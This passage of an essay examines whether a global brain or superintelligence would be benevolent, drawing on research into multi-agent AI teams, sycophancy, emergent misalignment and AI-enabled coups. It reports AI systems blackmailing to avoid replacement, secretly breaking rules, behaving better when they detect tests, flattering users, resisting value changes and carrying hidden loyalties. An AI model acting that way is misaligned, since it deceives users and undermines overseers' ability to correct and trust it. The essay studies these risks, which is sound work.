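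*Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012) reports that critics have suggested the collective intelligence factor is largely personality rather than intelligence. Even if it is intelligence, it shows only that some groups reliably outperform others, not that a group can outperform its best members, as a global brain would have to.

*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024), a study of the online platform Thinkscape, comes closer to testing that. It reports that groups discussing an IQ test through the platform scored 28 points above the average individual. On the harder half of the questions, they got 70.1% right, compared with 29.5% for individuals. The result is impressive, but the comparison is with the average person. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so in a random group of 35 people the highest scorer should be about 31 points above average. A group could therefore gain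 28 points just by identifying its highest scorer and using that person's answers.

That would still be useful, since groups often fail to do it. An older experiment, *Collective Intelligence Quantified for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving*, found that groups clearly beat the average individual on hard problems but did about as well as their best member. Discussion can also make people's answers worse, because they start repeating one another's mistakes. *Crowd IQ* (2024) avoids this by pooling answers people gave separately.

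### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are easier to study than people, because a researcher can run the same agents alone and together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The other three used direction by a coordinator, debate between equals, or a mix of the two. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions, and their computing budgets were matched.

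The results depended heavily on the task. The table gives the percentage change in success rate relative to a single agent's, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

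On the sixth kind of task, command-line work, separate agents gained 1.7% and a coordinated team lost 19.2%. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, but Minecraft planning doesn't because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took no time, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up the budget. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Their teams had no more than four agents, all running on models from 2025 or earlier, so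 the exact figures are weak evidence about a planet with billions of members.

Many earlier studies had reported larger benefits, partly because a team gets more tries. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also make several attempts. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised that to 71.5%, but taking the majority of five separate answers without any debate gave 74.7%.

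A simple model in the same paper shows how debate can do harm. Suppose that in each round, an agent with the wrong answer has a 20% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of being talked out of it. Accuracy then moves towards 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%, wherever it started. A team that starts at 50% improves to 55% after one round, while a team that starts at 80% drops to 76%. Debate therefore helps weak teams and hurts strong ones, which is roughly the pattern Kim and colleagues found.

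Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that when all the agents start with the same evidence, no conversation between them can add information about the answer. Conversation may help them use the evidence better, but so may letting one agent think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that at equal thinking budgets one agent did at least as well as a team, unless it had trouble using the long text it was given. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026), a team with two to three times the computing only matched a single agent.

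The case for joining minds is much stronger when they know different things. If three people each toss a coin in secret, any two of them can only guess whether the total number of heads is odd, but all three together can be certain. A doctor, an engineer and a farmer are in a similar position when each knows part of what is needed to solve a problem. But having all the parts is not enough. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among agents in a puzzle of this kind, the agents debated and did worse than if they had picked one of the four answers at random.

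Agents also struggle to defer to experts. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four different models hold four rounds of discussion, then took a majority vote. On standard tests, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. They fell short even when the researchers told them who the expert was, because they looked for a compromise between the expert and everyone else. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. Larger teams of models did worse. However, because the models tended to compromise, a single saboteur could do little damage.

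The most impressive success for many minds comes from dividing the work into very small steps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by giving agents one step at a time. Voting can make such reliability possible. An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 steps has practically no chance of completing a million without an error. If five agents vote on every step and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about once in 100 million steps, and the task will succeed about 99% of the time. But copies of one model often make the same mistakes. If they all get the same step wrong even once in 100,000 steps, the million-step task is almost certain to fail.

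Coordination also takes effort. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications were most efficient with about eight agents. Eight agents can form 28 pairs, while eight billion people can form about 32 billion billion, so a planetary mind could work only if almost none of those pairs had to communicate. Markets, science and Wikipedia all work roughly like that. These experiments give us reason not to assume that more connections mean more intelligence, but they don't refute Heylighen. They last for minutes or hours, whereas his best examples depend on people building on each other's work for years.

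### A tenth of a second

The speed of light would also limit a planetary mind. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes about 0.1 seconds to get there. A 3-gigahertz processor completes 300 million cycles in that time, and another 300 million before a reply can arrive. A signal crossing a 200-metre data centre takes only a millionth of a second, or 3,000 cycles. Sending signals through a vacuum instead of glass would cut the planetary delay only to about 0.07 seconds.

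People barely notice a delay of a tenth of a second, so a network of human minds could easily work together across the planet. But a mind that thought a million times faster than a person would experience that delay as about 28 hours. Its parts on different continents would have to think independently and exchange conclusions, as distant colleagues do by letter. They would have the problems that *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes in teams of AI agents, such as acting on conflicting information and waiting for the slowest member.

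The delay makes a single fast mind spread over the whole Earth very unlikely, so physics favours many minds. But one of them, or a government, might still rule the rest. In the early nineteenth century, Britain ruled much of India even though letters from London took months to arrive and officials in India settled most things themselves. A single machine mind could also avoid the delay by staying in one place.

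### A superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg thinks people can choose to have many superintelligences. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to "live on a dole of its output". Meta would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence to pursue their own goals. Zuckerberg has a commercial interest in describing his competitors this way, and one of them, Altman, also says that superintelligence should be cheap and widely available.

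Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay gives a better argument. People's values conflict, so a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', and he concludes that it could not be benevolent to everyone. He wants many agents with different goals to check one another. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today.

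A courtroom suits his argument because both sides take turns and a judge decides. Other conflicts favour whoever moves first. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Defenders had the same model but still needed time to deliver the fixes. Zuckerberg may be right to expect that widely available AI will eventually make software safer, but the attacks would come in the meantime.

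Billions of personal agents might also be less independent than they sound. If they all ran on a few models from one company, they would share flaws, and the company could alter them all with one update. Open weights help because users can keep a copy that nobody else controls. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta has resumed releasing some open models, and that its independent board will have to approve the safety criteria for releases. But Aguirre told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment", and called for a pause and for AI tools that people can control.

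Self-improving AI is the hardest case for Zuckerberg's plan, as he partly admits. He says that any laboratory that doesn't let its AI use a substantial amount of computing to improve itself will fall behind. He proposes that companies keep the significant majority of computing working on people's own goals. But suppose that, of every 100 units of computing, 90 work on those goals and 10 go to a system that becomes 100 times as efficient. That system would then have the equivalent of 1,000 units, or about 92% of the new total. The balance would survive only if the company that owned the system were willing to share the improvements with everybody else's agents almost immediately.

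## Whether greater intelligence would bring benevolence

Whether superintelligence arrives as one machine or as billions of agents, people will have to live with its goals. Zuckerberg proposes giving each agent its owner's goals. Some writers are more hopeful and think a sufficiently advanced intelligence would be kind without anyone having to make it so.

### Why a greater mind might be kinder

Heylighen bases his forecast of omnibenevolence on a process he sees on the web, where useful links grow stronger and the rest fade. He expects this process to keep increasing cooperation and reducing conflict. His paper *The Global Superorganism* also predicts that individuals will gain autonomy and hierarchies will decline.

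None of this requires people to care about each other, which makes it easier to believe. But it does require that the people who gain from a link don't gain at someone else's expense. Two firms that fix prices both benefit, so their link would grow stronger while their customers paid more. The process also doesn't help anyone who has nothing to offer, and people might have nothing to offer if AI systems did everything better. *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a published reply to a paper on a benevolent global brain, called the scenario plausible but found no strong argument that it was more likely than a disaster in which a single AI system became superintelligent first.

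What evolution selects for also differs from what makes people happy. Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024), in *The Third Story of the Universe*, accept that facts alone can't supply values, and describe the implicit value of their evolutionary story as the search for "fitness and synergy". But Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, points out that natural selection kept jealousy, anxiety and constant dissatisfaction because they helped our ancestors reproduce.

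Other optimists rely on history. Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) claims that ethics and empathy grow with the complexity of human networks, though for reasons that are still unclear. Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* describes a "moral Flynn effect", named after the long rise in IQ scores, and cites the abolition of legal slavery and the spread of civil rights. These gains are real, but intelligence doesn't fully explain them, since slaves rebelled and women campaigned for the vote. The article also predicted that the death penalty would disappear in the 2020s, but Amnesty International counted 1,518 executions in 2024, the most since 2015.

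How people treat animals may be a better guide to how a superintelligence would treat people. Humans understand other species far better than they did two centuries ago, and they also kill many more animals for food. Pearce thinks billions of factory-farmed animals spend most of their lives in a state worse than feeling nothing.

Pearce still believes that a complete intelligence would be kind, because he counts understanding other minds as part of intelligence. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get cut. A "full-spectrum superintelligence" would have this ability for every mind, so it would know each person's suffering from the inside. He argues that if it thought your agony didn't matter, it would be missing a fact about the world, much as if it had never learned the second law of thermodynamics.

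A sociopath who knows that his victims suffer and doesn't care is an obvious counterexample to the claim that greater intelligence would bring benevolence. Pearce replies that the sociopath knows about the pain but doesn't feel it. You pull your hand out of a fire without first working out whether you ought to, and Pearce argues that a mind that felt everyone's pain this directly would respond to all of it.

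But people can also escape someone else's pain by looking away. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 students watch a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Among students who believed that Elaine was unlike them, 64% volunteered if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% did if they could leave. Among those who believed she was like them, 82% volunteered if they would have to keep watching and 91% if they could leave. Distress alone mostly made people want to get away. Pearce must therefore also assume that a mind which feels a pain will try to end it for the sufferer's sake instead of switching off the feeling, which would be easy for a superintelligence that could edit itself.

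His argument doesn't give us reason to expect benevolence from computers either. He doesn't think digital computers are conscious, so on his view a very capable one might fill the world with bliss or misery without being aware of it.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended this view in *On What Matters* (2011), and hoped to show that careful people who start from rival moral theories would end up agreeing. If he was right, a superintelligence might discover that cruelty is wrong just as it might discover a theorem.

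An intelligence that discovered a moral truth would still have to act on it. Plenty of people think it is wrong to eat meat and eat it anyway. Internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive to avoid it. Many moral realists reject internalism, and even if it is true, a stronger desire could outweigh that motive. Realists can't settle this by pointing to good people who followed their moral reasoning, because those people may have wanted to be good before they started reasoning.

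### Any goal with almost any intelligence

Bostrom set out the best-known reasons for doubt in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one an agent has for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He sees no contradiction in a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible.

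Bostrom can accept that moral truths exist. Perhaps a fully rational being would have to care about them, but a machine could be extremely good at planning without being fully rational in that sense. Pearce could refuse to call a paperclip-making machine superintelligent, but it might still outwit people.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, so a goal that sounds harmless could still be dangerous. The intermediate goals he lists are preserving itself, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. A machine that counts sand could have no hostility toward people and still have reason to seek more computers so that it could count more reliably, and to stop anyone from switching it off, since that would end the count.

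Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon replied in 2022 that this case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence to take over the world, and in humans that includes the ability to reflect on goals and change them. The orthogonality thesis, in their view, is plausible only for the narrower skill of pursuing a fixed goal. This is a good objection to the idea of a brilliant machine that can't question its goal of making paperclips. But a machine could question its goal and still keep it, just as parents can understand why evolution made them love their children and go on loving them.

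Other philosophers have tested instrumental convergence more formally. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that they would favour choices that left less to chance, preserved their desires and kept more options open. He found no general tendency towards the rest of Bostrom's list, and concluded that the tendencies he did find only weakly support a forecast of catastrophe. Christian Tarsney argued in 2025 that the tendency to seek power is often little help in predicting what an agent will do, because nobody can rank its options by power without knowing more about its goals. But he thinks it is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the kind of agent at issue here.

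Even if Bostrom is right about orthogonality, he has shown only that a malign superintelligence is possible. A pack of cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders, but a new pack comes sorted because the factory sorts it. Likewise, an AI system's chance of having bad goals depends on the process that produces it. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, and then reward it for helpful and harmless answers. This makes good values much more likely than if the model's goals were chosen at random.

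Greater intelligence wouldn't guarantee benevolence, and recursive self-improvement could compound a small error rate. If each generation of AI has a 98% chance of passing good values to the next, and nobody corrects the failures, the chance that those values survive 20 generations is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The likelihood of benevolence therefore depends mostly on how AI is trained and what developers reward.

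### What users reward

According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Wright argues in *The God Test* that competition for users selects for deception in AI. Companies give their models the traits that users prefer, and users don't reliably prefer honesty. People will also want AI systems to be their friends, therapists and lawyers, and they expect people in those roles to shade the truth when that is useful. Wright concludes that people would push AI systems towards deceit even if nothing in the nature of intelligence did.

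The reviewer agrees that the effect is real but doesn't see why it is a bigger danger than the ones earlier AI critics have described. The reviewer also gives an example of the market rewarding something better. Companies have had good reasons to make their models less tribal, and regular users are coming to trust those models as impartial sources.

Some good evidence supports Wright. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and it concluded that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering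 answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again.

Batu El and James Zou (2025) tested the effects of competition by training two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were also AI models, so the exact figures may not apply to people, but the direction fits what Cheng and colleagues found.

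Markets do reward honesty where customers can check. A programmer soon drops a model whose code doesn't run. Suppose that a pleasing falsehood gains a company g in goodwill if the user never finds out, costs it L if the user does, and has a probability c of coming to light. The falsehood pays when:

(1 − c)g > cL

If users catch half of all falsehoods, lying is worthwhile only when the loss from getting caught is smaller than the gain. If they catch one in a hundred, lying is worthwhile unless that loss is more than 99 times the gain. Users catch fewer errors as questions get harder, so competition would favour honesty least on questions that only a superintelligence can answer. Independent AI systems that check each other's answers could increase the share of falsehoods caught, provided that they didn't have the same faults.

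Wright's argument undermines Heylighen's mechanism, in which users strengthen the links that benefit them, because Cheng's participants strengthened a link that flattered them. The argument doesn't show that AI systems will turn against people, and a flattering machine could be harmless in other ways.

### Capability and values in present models

Researchers have started to measure whether more capable models have better values, and their results give little support to the idea that greater capability improves values. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They then gave each outcome a score and checked how well the scores predicted a model's choices. The scores can predict the choices well only if the choices are consistent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C,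 and C to A, no set of scores will fit all three preferences.

The scores fitted the preferences better in models that did better on a general knowledge test, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the preferences were circular (preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A). But consistent values can still be bad. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models were also more resistant to future changes in their values, a tendency Bostrom predicted.

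Ariba Khan and colleagues objected in 2025 that the finding about lives depends heavily on making the model choose. When they let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, it mostly treated the lives as equal. So the original experiment is better evidence that large models answer consistently than that they hold the particular values it seemed to uncover.

They may not act consistently either. In "The Hot Mess of AI" (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors into two parts. An archer whose arrows all land in the same place to the left of the target has a bias, while one whose arrows land all over the place has variance. They defined a model's incoherence as:

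variance/(bias² + variance)

On this measure of incoherence, a machine that single-mindedly pursued the wrong goal would score near 0, and one that failed at random would score near 1. The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of a machine single-mindedly pursuing a goal such as making paperclips, though a powerful system that fails at random could still do a lot of damage.

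Greater capability has not simply brought greater honesty either. Richard Ren and colleagues built a test called MASK (2025), in which a model answers a factual question in a neutral setting and is then given a reason to lie about the answer. Across 30 models, the larger ones got more facts right but were no more honest.

Small changes in training can have large effects on a model's values. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a chosen set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, it then gave malicious or alarming answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It vanished when the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a security class, so the model had apparently picked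 up the bad intentions behind the code and not just the flaws.

In the version they published in *Nature* in January 2026, they reported a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a more capable model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but greater capability clearly gave no protection. OpenAI undid most of the damage in one such model by training it on about 120 good examples. A model's values seem to be linked, so training it well in one area can improve its behavior in others, but a mistake can also spread.

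Results from developers' own tests look much better. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive who planned to replace the model was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has never attempted blackmail in this test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. The rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%.

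This improvement is impressive, but developers achieved it by training against bad behaviour. Their later models are both more capable and better trained, so the improvement can't show that intelligence caused the better behaviour. Newer models also don't always behave better. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more prone than earlier models to mislead people. In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by almost every measure but also as probably its riskiest, because people would trust a more capable model with harder tasks and more freedom.

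### What a clean test result leaves open

Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests it is given. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of doing this, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So the result can't exclude a rate of 0.3% with more than 95% confidence. At that failure rate, a model that made a million decisions a day would fail about 3,000 times.

That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and models increasingly detect when they don't. OpenAI and Apollo found that their training made o3's output more likely to mention being tested, and that this awareness reduced its bad behaviour. Part of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore be due to better detection of tests.

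A much stronger model would also have options that no present model has. Nobody can safely give an AI system a real chance to take over the world to see whether it declines. An employee who has never stolen from the till gives her manager some evidence of honesty, but less evidence of what she would do with the keys to an unmonitored bank vault. Tests can catch a dangerous model, and researchers who look inside a model may find signs of deception that don't show in its behaviour. Nobody has yet tried either method on a system more intelligent than the people using it.

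### The greatest happiness, with the power to pursue it

A superintelligence that was benevolent in Heylighen's sense would aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. It would then have to maximise both total happiness and the number of people who benefit, and these goals can conflict. If a policy gives one unit of happiness to each of 51 people and takes five units from each of 49 others, the majority benefits but total happiness falls by 194 units. Jeremy Bentham, who made the phrase famous, later dropped "the greatest number" because a majority of 2,001 could use it to justify sacrificing the other 2,000.

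Maximising total happiness is at least consistent, but it has very strange consequences when the maximiser has enough power. Pearce writes that a classical utilitarian seems committed to turning all the matter and energy within reach into "utilitronium", a fairly uniform material arranged for maximum bliss. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If utilitronium could produce a thousand times as much happiness from the same power, each person the machine kept alive would reduce the total by as much happiness as 999 people could enjoy. The best outcome by this standard would include the extinction of intelligent life. Even most successionists would object, since utilitronium wouldn't think.

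Human utilitarians rarely reach such conclusions, partly because their knowledge and power are limited. A surgeon who considers killing one healthy patient to save five with his organs has to worry that she has misjudged the case, or that the news will frighten people away from hospitals. A nearly omniscient and omnipotent machine would face much less of either risk, so utilitarianism would permit it to do things that the surgeon would be right to avoid.

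Heylighen doesn't want this. In the abstract reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, he hopes the global brain will help individuals develop their abilities as far as possible and keep creating new knowledge. He also warns against "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality. But a person who enjoys an illusion is happy, and a machine that counted only happiness would have no reason to end it. So Heylighen must also care about truth and achievement, which his definition of omnibenevolence leaves out.

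A utilitarian could revise the aim to count what people would want if they were well informed, which for most would include staying alive and knowing the truth. Pearce suggests instead that intelligent beings could live with varying degrees of bliss, so that they still had reasons to prefer one thing to another, and he calls the best arrangement "very much an open question". These versions are much more attractive than utilitronium, but a machine would have to choose between them, and a small difference in how the aim was worded could determine whether humans survived.

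Principia Cybernetica, a project Heylighen helps edit, rejects the idea of a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good because combining these traits leads to contradictions. Believers have long had to explain why such a God would allow suffering, and many answer that he values human freedom. A machine that valued only happiness would not have this reason to avoid interfering in people's lives.

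## What would become of individuals and of disagreement

In a healthy adult, tens of billions of cells destroy themselves every day, and the body would be in danger if they stopped. So an organism can work very well without being good for its parts. This worry came up in Kuo's interview with Wright as the "cell's-eye view." If humanity is becoming a planetary organism, people could infer very little from its health about whether they would enjoy being part of it.

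In his best-known book, Teilhard argued that "union differentiates". Cells in a body become different types, such as nerve and muscle, and he thought people would likewise become more distinct as they drew together, provided that affection united them. He thought totalitarian states produced uniformity because they treated people as things and joined them by force.

But something can be distinct without being free. A red blood cell becomes highly distinctive by expelling its nucleus, after which it can never divide again. In 2002 the biologist Daniel McShea found that cells in animals and plants had fewer kinds of internal parts than single cells that live alone. Specialized cells can safely lose abilities that the rest of the body supplies.

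Heylighen hopes that a global brain would challenge people as well as support them, but he also fears that they will lose abilities. The same technology could have both effects, since an AI tutor can set a pupil a harder problem or do the pupil's homework. People like models that flatter them, which suggests that many would choose to have the work done for them.

But people differ from cells in ways that should make the comparison less frightening. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so a skin cell that dies for the body loses nothing in evolutionary terms. People have their own aims, and as far as anyone knows, they can suffer and cells can't. Spencer concluded from this that a society exists for the benefit of its members, not the other way round. People can also strike, vote or emigrate, though a strike works only if somebody needs the strikers' labour, and AI could remove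 that need.

### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system plots against them. People openly steer economies, cultures and governments when they vote or boycott a company, but the paper argues that they have a less visible and more important influence because none of these systems can run without them. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and willing officials, so even autocrats have had a reason to fund schools.

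If machines did the work better, competition would gradually remove that reason. A firm that had a person check every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would lead employers to automate those jobs sooner. Workers might get no warning from their wages. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

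People could grow richer while losing influence. Suppose the part of the economy that serves people grows by 3% a year, while a part that serves only AI systems starts at a hundredth of its size and grows by 30% a year. After 20 years, people are 81% richer and the two parts are about equal. After 40 years, people are more than three times as rich as at the start, but the part that serves them makes up less than 1% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI systems then outbid people for land and energy to the point where people could no longer afford necessities.

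They expect something similar in culture. Ideologies that ruined their followers have always eventually run out of them, which limited the harm they could do. That limit would disappear if AI systems could keep an ideology going without human followers. As a small early example, they cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

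Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might be unable to stop the process even if they noticed it, because each loss would weaken the defences against the others. For example, companies that profited from automation would spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion. The researchers say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

I think the best reply is that if people own the machines, they also own the income the machines produce, so there may never be a large part of the economy that serves only AI. Kulveit and colleagues respond that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to oversee. That would be a serious problem, but owners with trustworthy AI advisers might manage it, much as shareholders can own an airline without knowing anything about engineering.

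Governments also don't respond only to what they need. Norway's government has had a huge income from oil for decades and still answers to its voters, though Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Rich countries support many people who will never work again. These examples show that institutions can outlast some of the incentives that created them, but neither comes from a country that could do without nearly all its workers.

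*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for all assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption could easily be wrong. Mass unemployment might lead to bans or riots, or to a slump that left nobody able to pay for the next generation of AI. So Kulveit and colleagues explain well how the pressures would work, but give much less reason to think people would fail to push back in time.

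### A coup with few conspirators

People could also lose power to other people. "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a country. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs help from many people, who may refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

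AI could replace people who might refuse to help someone seize power. A head of state could openly demand military AI systems that obey only him. A developer could secretly train a model to serve the developer, and that model could pass its hidden loyalty on to the models it helped build. Or the leaders of one company or government project could keep the most capable systems for themselves, which would give them the equivalent of thousands of brilliant strategists and hackers when nobody else had it.

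Secrecy would also be easier. If a plot needs 500 people to keep quiet, and each independently has a 99% chance of doing so, it stays secret less than 1% of the time. A plot that needs five people and many loyal AI systems stays secret about 95% of the time. Real conspirators influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much protection a country gets because a coup needs so many people.

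One reply is that human refusal has never been a reliable safeguard. Political scientists have counted nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, and about half succeeded. AI systems that refused to break the law for anyone might make a coup harder than it is now. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build in this refusal, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions.

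These precautions are sensible and require far less sacrifice than stopping AI development. They are weakest against secret loyalties, because a model could behave perfectly in every test and act on a secret loyalty only when given a signal the testers didn't know. They also depend on the cooperation of the people best placed to stage a coup. A country would be safest if it adopted them before anyone had a large lead in AI.

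### Values that never change

A regime that took power with AI might be able to keep it for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) describe a feature of society as locked in when its long-run form goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. They argue that once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, lock-in could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution to pursue some set of values and let it defend itself.

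Such an institution would first have to keep a record of its values, possibly in the form of an AI model that could judge new cases. This is the easy part, because computers can correct copying errors. Suppose that it stores nine copies of a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each, and that every bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each day. Every day the nine copies vote on each bit. A vote goes wrong only if at least five copies have flipped, which has a probability of about:

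126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸

There are 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and a million years has 3.65 × 10⁸ days. If errors are independent, the chance that even one bit is wrong at any time in that period is therefore less than one in a million.

Making sure the institution keeps acting on those values is harder, because AI systems that learn from experience may change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original model whenever a difficult question comes up, telling it only what it needs to know, and having several copies vote. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

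The institution would also need to survive the threats that ended past regimes: the deaths of rulers, foreign invasions, rebellions and inventions that upset the social order. A dominant institution with AI could remove most of these threats. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who copied his mind, or trained an AI to imitate it, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A later dictator might not need to spy on people, because he could design a population that genuinely supported him.

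A society could lock in its values without a dictator. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older generations die and people with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may partly work the same way. If parents could choose their children's moral views, or people lived forever, each society might keep the moral mistakes it had at the time. Most people in 1700 would have chosen to pass on beliefs about slavery and women that almost everyone now rejects.

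Sceptics reply that the effects of any event eventually fade, since no empire has lasted and every founder who tried to bind later generations has eventually failed. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles in a slot, and that the causes of past change may be about to disappear. His *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) adds that short periods of entrenchment can turn into longer ones, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who were secure for a decade could use that time to develop ways to stay secure for longer.

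A regime's chance of lasting depends heavily on whether its risk of falling declines over time. If the risk is 50% every decade, the regime has about a 0.1% chance of lasting a century. If the risk is 50% in the first decade but then halves each decade, to 25%, 12.5% and so on, the regime has about a 29% chance of lasting forever.

Nobody knows whether the risk would keep falling like that, since rulers quarrel and grow careless when they feel secure. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in is feasible, and they allow that hardly anyone might want an institution they could never change. I find their case for feasibility fairly convincing, except that it assumes people will learn to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend. If people don't learn this, Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems with goals nobody chose would probably rule instead.

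### Whether shared AI narrows thought

Disagreement could also fade without anyone suppressing it, if most people got their ideas from a few similar models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as for a story or a slogan. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models and analysed 25 of the models in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each request. They used software to convert every answer into a list of numbers and scored how similar two answers were by comparing their lists. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

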